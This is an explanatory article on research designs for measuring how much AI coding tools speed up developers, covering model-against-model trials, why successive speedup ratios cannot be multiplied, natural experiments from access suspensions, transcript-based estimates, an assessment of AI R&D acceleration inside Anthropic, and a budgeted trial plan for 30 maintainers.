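Nobody has to work without AI if the trial compares two models. METR tried this in a pilot by Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud, published on November 30, 2026. The researchers randomly assigned each participant either Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Participants all had eight hours of active time to speed up the same script for fine-tuning, which means training an existing AI model further on new data.

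The measure of success was how fast the script ran. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what participants with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a time uplift of about 1.8 (8 / 4.4) relative to the older model. METR published the pilot as an unpolished research note, which gets less review than its main research.

Fixing the hours and measuring the result gives a meaningful comparison of time even though nobody finishes optimizing a script. But when progress levels off, the calculation is sensitive to small differences in the result. For example, the average script might take 28 minutes to run after eight hours of work with Opus 4.6, while participants with Fable 5 might get it down to 30 minutes after three hours and 28 minutes after 4.4 hours. The ratio of working times is then 8/4.4, or about 1.8. If the Opus group had been slightly unlucky and finished at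 30 minutes, the ratio would have been 8/3, or about 2.7, so a two-minute difference in run time would have increased the apparent advantage by about half.

The time limit counts only a person's active time, so a model that can run experiments unattended for hours can produce a large ratio even if the work takes all night. That is the right measure if researchers' attention is the scarce resource, but a team waiting for the result would also want to know the elapsed time and the computing cost. Running each model on the task with no person involved would also be useful, because it would show how much the participants contributed.

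Optimizing a script also suits AI agents unusually well, because they can make a change, time the script and try again without asking anyone whether the result is better. Much of a maintainer's work can't be measured automatically like this, so the ratio from a single such task could be far from the ratio for fixing bugs in a mature library.

Researchers could also compare an older and a newer model in developers' own repositories. Developers would list their issues, as in METR's earlier trials, and the researchers would randomly assign one of the two models to each issue. Developers would have much less reason to hold issues back, because they would have a capable agent in either case. They would also work on familiar code and to real standards, which a set task lacks. The comparison could become unreliable if the newer model were so much better that developers began to avoid the older one.

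### Why the ratios can't be multiplied

Researchers could in principle chain comparisons between successive models to estimate the effect of the latest one without any more AI-free work. If each new model were 1.8 times as fast as the last, two generations would give a factor of 3.2, which researchers would then multiply by one old estimate of AI against no AI.

Multiplying the speedups from successive comparisons gives the exact overall speedup when the same people do the same task to the same standard throughout. If a task takes ten hours by hand, five with one model and two and a half with the next, each step is a speedup of 2, and the overall speedup is 4. In practice, several things change between comparisons.

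Multiplying the speedups from two trials gives a combined speedup only for work that both trials measured. In a 40-hour week, a developer may have 20 hours of work that AI can speed up and 20 that it can't. If one model halves the time for the first kind, the week falls to 30 hours, and if its successor halves that time again, the week falls to 25. The speedup for the whole week is 40/25, or 1.6. Researchers who tested both models only on the work they help with would multiply 2 by 2 and get 4. The early-2025 trial measured AI's effect on maintainers' issues, and the November 2026 pilot measured progress on one optimization task, so the product of their results would not describe either kind of work.

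The target also changes between pilots. METR's ratio is based on the time needed to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight hours. A later pilot that compared Fable 5 with its successor in the same way would use what people with Fable 5 achieved in eight hours, which is a harder target. Someone working by hand might need 16 hours to reach the easier target and 100 to reach the harder one, or might never reach the harder one. A chain of these ratios therefore has no single AI-free time to start from.

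If developers lose practice at working without AI, an old estimate of their speed without it also goes out of date. Random errors accumulate as ratios are multiplied. If five independent ratios could each be wrong by a factor of 1.3 in either direction, their product could be wrong by a factor of about 1.8.

Researchers who want to track AI's total effect over the years therefore still need some work done without AI. They could reuse the same task each year and ask a small group of people who haven't seen it to do it without AI.

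### When access changes outside a trial

Companies and developers take up AI tools at different times, so researchers can compare the change in output among those who have just adopted a tool with the change over the same weeks among those who haven't yet. Chen and Stratton's study of 718 firms used this staggered-adoption design. No one has to agree to take part, so the most enthusiastic users are included. But a firm may adopt a tool just as it begins a large project, and the project would then account for part of the rise in output.

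A company can remove this doubt by randomizing the order in which its teams get access, as some companies did in the Copilot experiments of Cui and colleagues. Most employees will more readily wait two months for a new tool than give up an old one. By late 2026 nearly all developers have an AI tool, so a company would usually be randomizing access to a newer model. The result would have the same limits as any other comparison between models.

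Occasionally an outside event takes a tool away. On June 12, 2026, three days after Fable 5 became available, a US export control directive suspended access to it for 19 days. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) used the suspension as a natural experiment. Claude Code can record the model's name in a pull request, which let Hua identify 297 developers who had used Fable 5 before the suspension and 8,908 who used Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5. Fable 5 users switched almost at once. The share of their pull requests naming Fable 5 fell from 82.3% to 0.9%, and most of the rest named Opus 4.8.

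Hua compared the share of pull requests merged within seven days when the model was available with the share during the suspension. The estimated effect is the difference among Fable 5 users minus the difference among other developers between the same dates. It was 1.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.4 to +4.3. Hua also studied developers who moved to a newer Opus or Sonnet model during 2026. They merged 2.4% more pull requests a week than developers who didn't switch, with an interval from −4.9% to +10.2%.

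The suspension solves the problem of timing, because developers didn't choose when to lose the model. The merge rate could hardly have improved, since developers who upgraded were already getting 94.5% of their pull requests merged within a week. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests from the suspension study, 95% were merged by their own authors and 90% had no approval from any other account, so a merge in these projects often means only that the author was satisfied.

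Treated developers also did not always use Fable 5 after access returned. Only 26.9% of their pull requests named it, which dilutes the effect of access. Hua estimates an effect of 2.7 points on pull requests that did use it, again with an interval that includes zero.

These findings don't contradict METR's factor of 1.8. A developer who finishes each change in half the time may attempt larger changes or stop work earlier, and neither would alter the merge rate. The weekly counts are more informative because they make it unlikely that the upgrades Hua studied raised the number of merged pull requests by much more than 10%. A ratio measured on a set task may therefore be a poor forecast of how much more a project will ship.

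Researchers would learn more from a sudden loss of AI access if a group of maintainers were already logging their forecasts and active time. METR plans to keep observing its pool of open-source developers. With such logs, researchers could use the next suspension or long outage to estimate time per task, perhaps even for people who would never volunteer to work without their usual model.

### Estimating the missing time from transcripts and code

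Researchers can also leave everyone's access to AI unchanged and estimate how long AI-assisted work would have taken without it. METR's transcript study of its own technical staff did this with 5,305 Claude Code sessions, according to author Amy Deng's summary in METR's *Notes*. The research group Epoch AI has applied the same idea to merged pull requests in OpenAI's public Codex repository. For each one, three AI models estimate how many hours an experienced engineer would need to reproduce the change alone and without AI.

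Epoch AI finds that on a small but growing share of days, a contributor's output would have taken an engineer working without AI more than 24 hours. If the contributor worked an eight-hour day, the time uplift is at least threefold. This is uplift on new tasks, so it can be much larger than the uplift in value. The estimates are also based on merged code, so if an AI tool wrote twice as much code as the job required, an engineer would need longer to reproduce it and the tool would appear to have saved more time.

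Transcripts have the opposite selection problem from METR's late-2025 trial, because they cover only the tasks that people gave to AI, which are probably the ones where it helps most. A range for AI's effect on a group of developers might use a trial for its lower end and transcripts for its upper end, though neither limit would be certain. The AI models' estimates of human time also need checking, for example by having a few engineers reproduce some of the smaller changes by hand without having seen the originals.

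Tests of agents working alone are cheaper still because they require no developers, and METR continues to build them. But passing automated tests is a lower standard than satisfying a maintainer. METR found that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the test-passing pull requests that recent agents wrote for SWE-bench Verified, a common coding benchmark.

### Assessment from inside a company

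Some of the people whose productivity matters most for AI research are employed by companies that won't ask them to stop using AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) instead examines whether Anthropic's models are improving faster and whether AI is the reason.

Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that over 11 weeks between August and October 2026, METR's team examined internal performance data on released and unreleased models, figures on training compute and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 people. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) gives the figure as 1.9, measured by Anthropic's scores on the AECI benchmark.

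The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how researchers treat the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when they include other companies' models. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. On the simplest reading, if the pace has doubled, Anthropic would have reached about 1.2 times its old pace without AI, and AI raised that to 2 times.

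This attribution is the weakest part of the assessment, because there is no version of Anthropic working without AI to compare with. Readers also cannot see much of the evidence, because Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and, according to METR, removed more than half of what METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that the redactions mattered, and it adds that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. An earlier METR evaluation had an even narrower basis. Before the release of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) asked whether the model would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's research, and had ten business days to test it on five tasks.

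A doubling in the pace of model improvement differs from a doubling in developers' speed, because progress also depends on computing power and on which ideas happen to work. Researchers could become three times as productive while models improved only twice as fast. Kwa estimated an uplift in value above 2 for Anthropic's researchers from the amount of code they merge. That figure is close to the doubling in model improvement but measures something different, so the agreement between them is weak support for either.

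### Choosing a design

| Design | Question it can answer | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| AI-free tasks made rare | How much does AI change the time for developers' own tasks? | Developers who refuse any AI-free work |
| Short, well-paid trial | How much does AI change the time for a few days of small tasks? | Long jobs and tasks that developers postpone |
| Set task | How much does AI change the time for this task? | The benefit of knowing one's own code |
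| Assignment by developer | What happens when someone works entirely with or without AI? | Developers who won't risk losing AI completely |
| Paid abstention | How much is AI worth to developers, in their own opinion? | Time saved by those who ask for the most money |
| Model against model | How much faster is work with the newer model? | The effect of AI compared with none |
| Staggered or suspended access | Does output change when access does? | Time saved that doesn't become extra output |
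| Transcripts and merged code | How long would AI-assisted work have taken by hand? | Work done without AI, and the value of the results |
| Assessment inside a company | Is the company's research speeding up? | A firm estimate of AI's share |

Suppose a team has 30 maintainers and $100,000 to measure how much AI changes the time their planned work takes. Setting aside $10,000 for checks leaves enough for 600 hours of work at $150 an hour. That is 20 hours per maintainer, or about 300 two-hour tasks in total. The next table shows the smallest time saving that each design would have an 80% chance of detecting, if completion times vary as much as they did in the early-2025 trial.

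| Design | AI-free work | Smallest detectable saving |
|---|---|---|
| Half of all tasks without AI | Five tasks each | 18% |
| A fifth of all tasks without AI | Two tasks each | 22% |
| Half of the maintainers without AI | Ten tasks each for 15 people | 21% to 28% |
| One eight-hour set task | One task each for 15 people | 47% |

The range in the third row depends on how similar each maintainer's tasks are to one another. The set task would use only $36,000 of the budget, but 30 people doing one task each are too few to detect anything except a very large effect.

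The team should choose the second design. Compared with an even split, it reduces the AI-free work from 150 tasks to 60 but loses four percentage points of sensitivity. Each maintainer lists everything they expect to do in the next month and forecasts how long each item will take with and without AI. The researchers draw ten tasks of suitable size from each list and choose two of them at random for AI-free work. Because maintainers don't select the ten tasks, they have less opportunity to leave out the ones they would hate to do without AI. The remaining $10,000 pays for following up dropped tasks and for reviewers to check whether the finished work matches its description, without knowing whether AI was allowed.

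Before spending anything, the team should ask all 30 maintainers privately whether they would accept two AI-free tasks at that rate. If only two or three refuse, the trial can go ahead and report how many refused and why. If ten refuse, the trial would miss a third of the people it is meant to represent, and paying the others more wouldn't bring them back. The team would then do better to allow AI on all 300 tasks and randomly assign one of two models to each. This design could detect an 18% time saving from the better model, which would help the team decide which one to pay for, but it would not measure how much time either model saves compared with working by hand.
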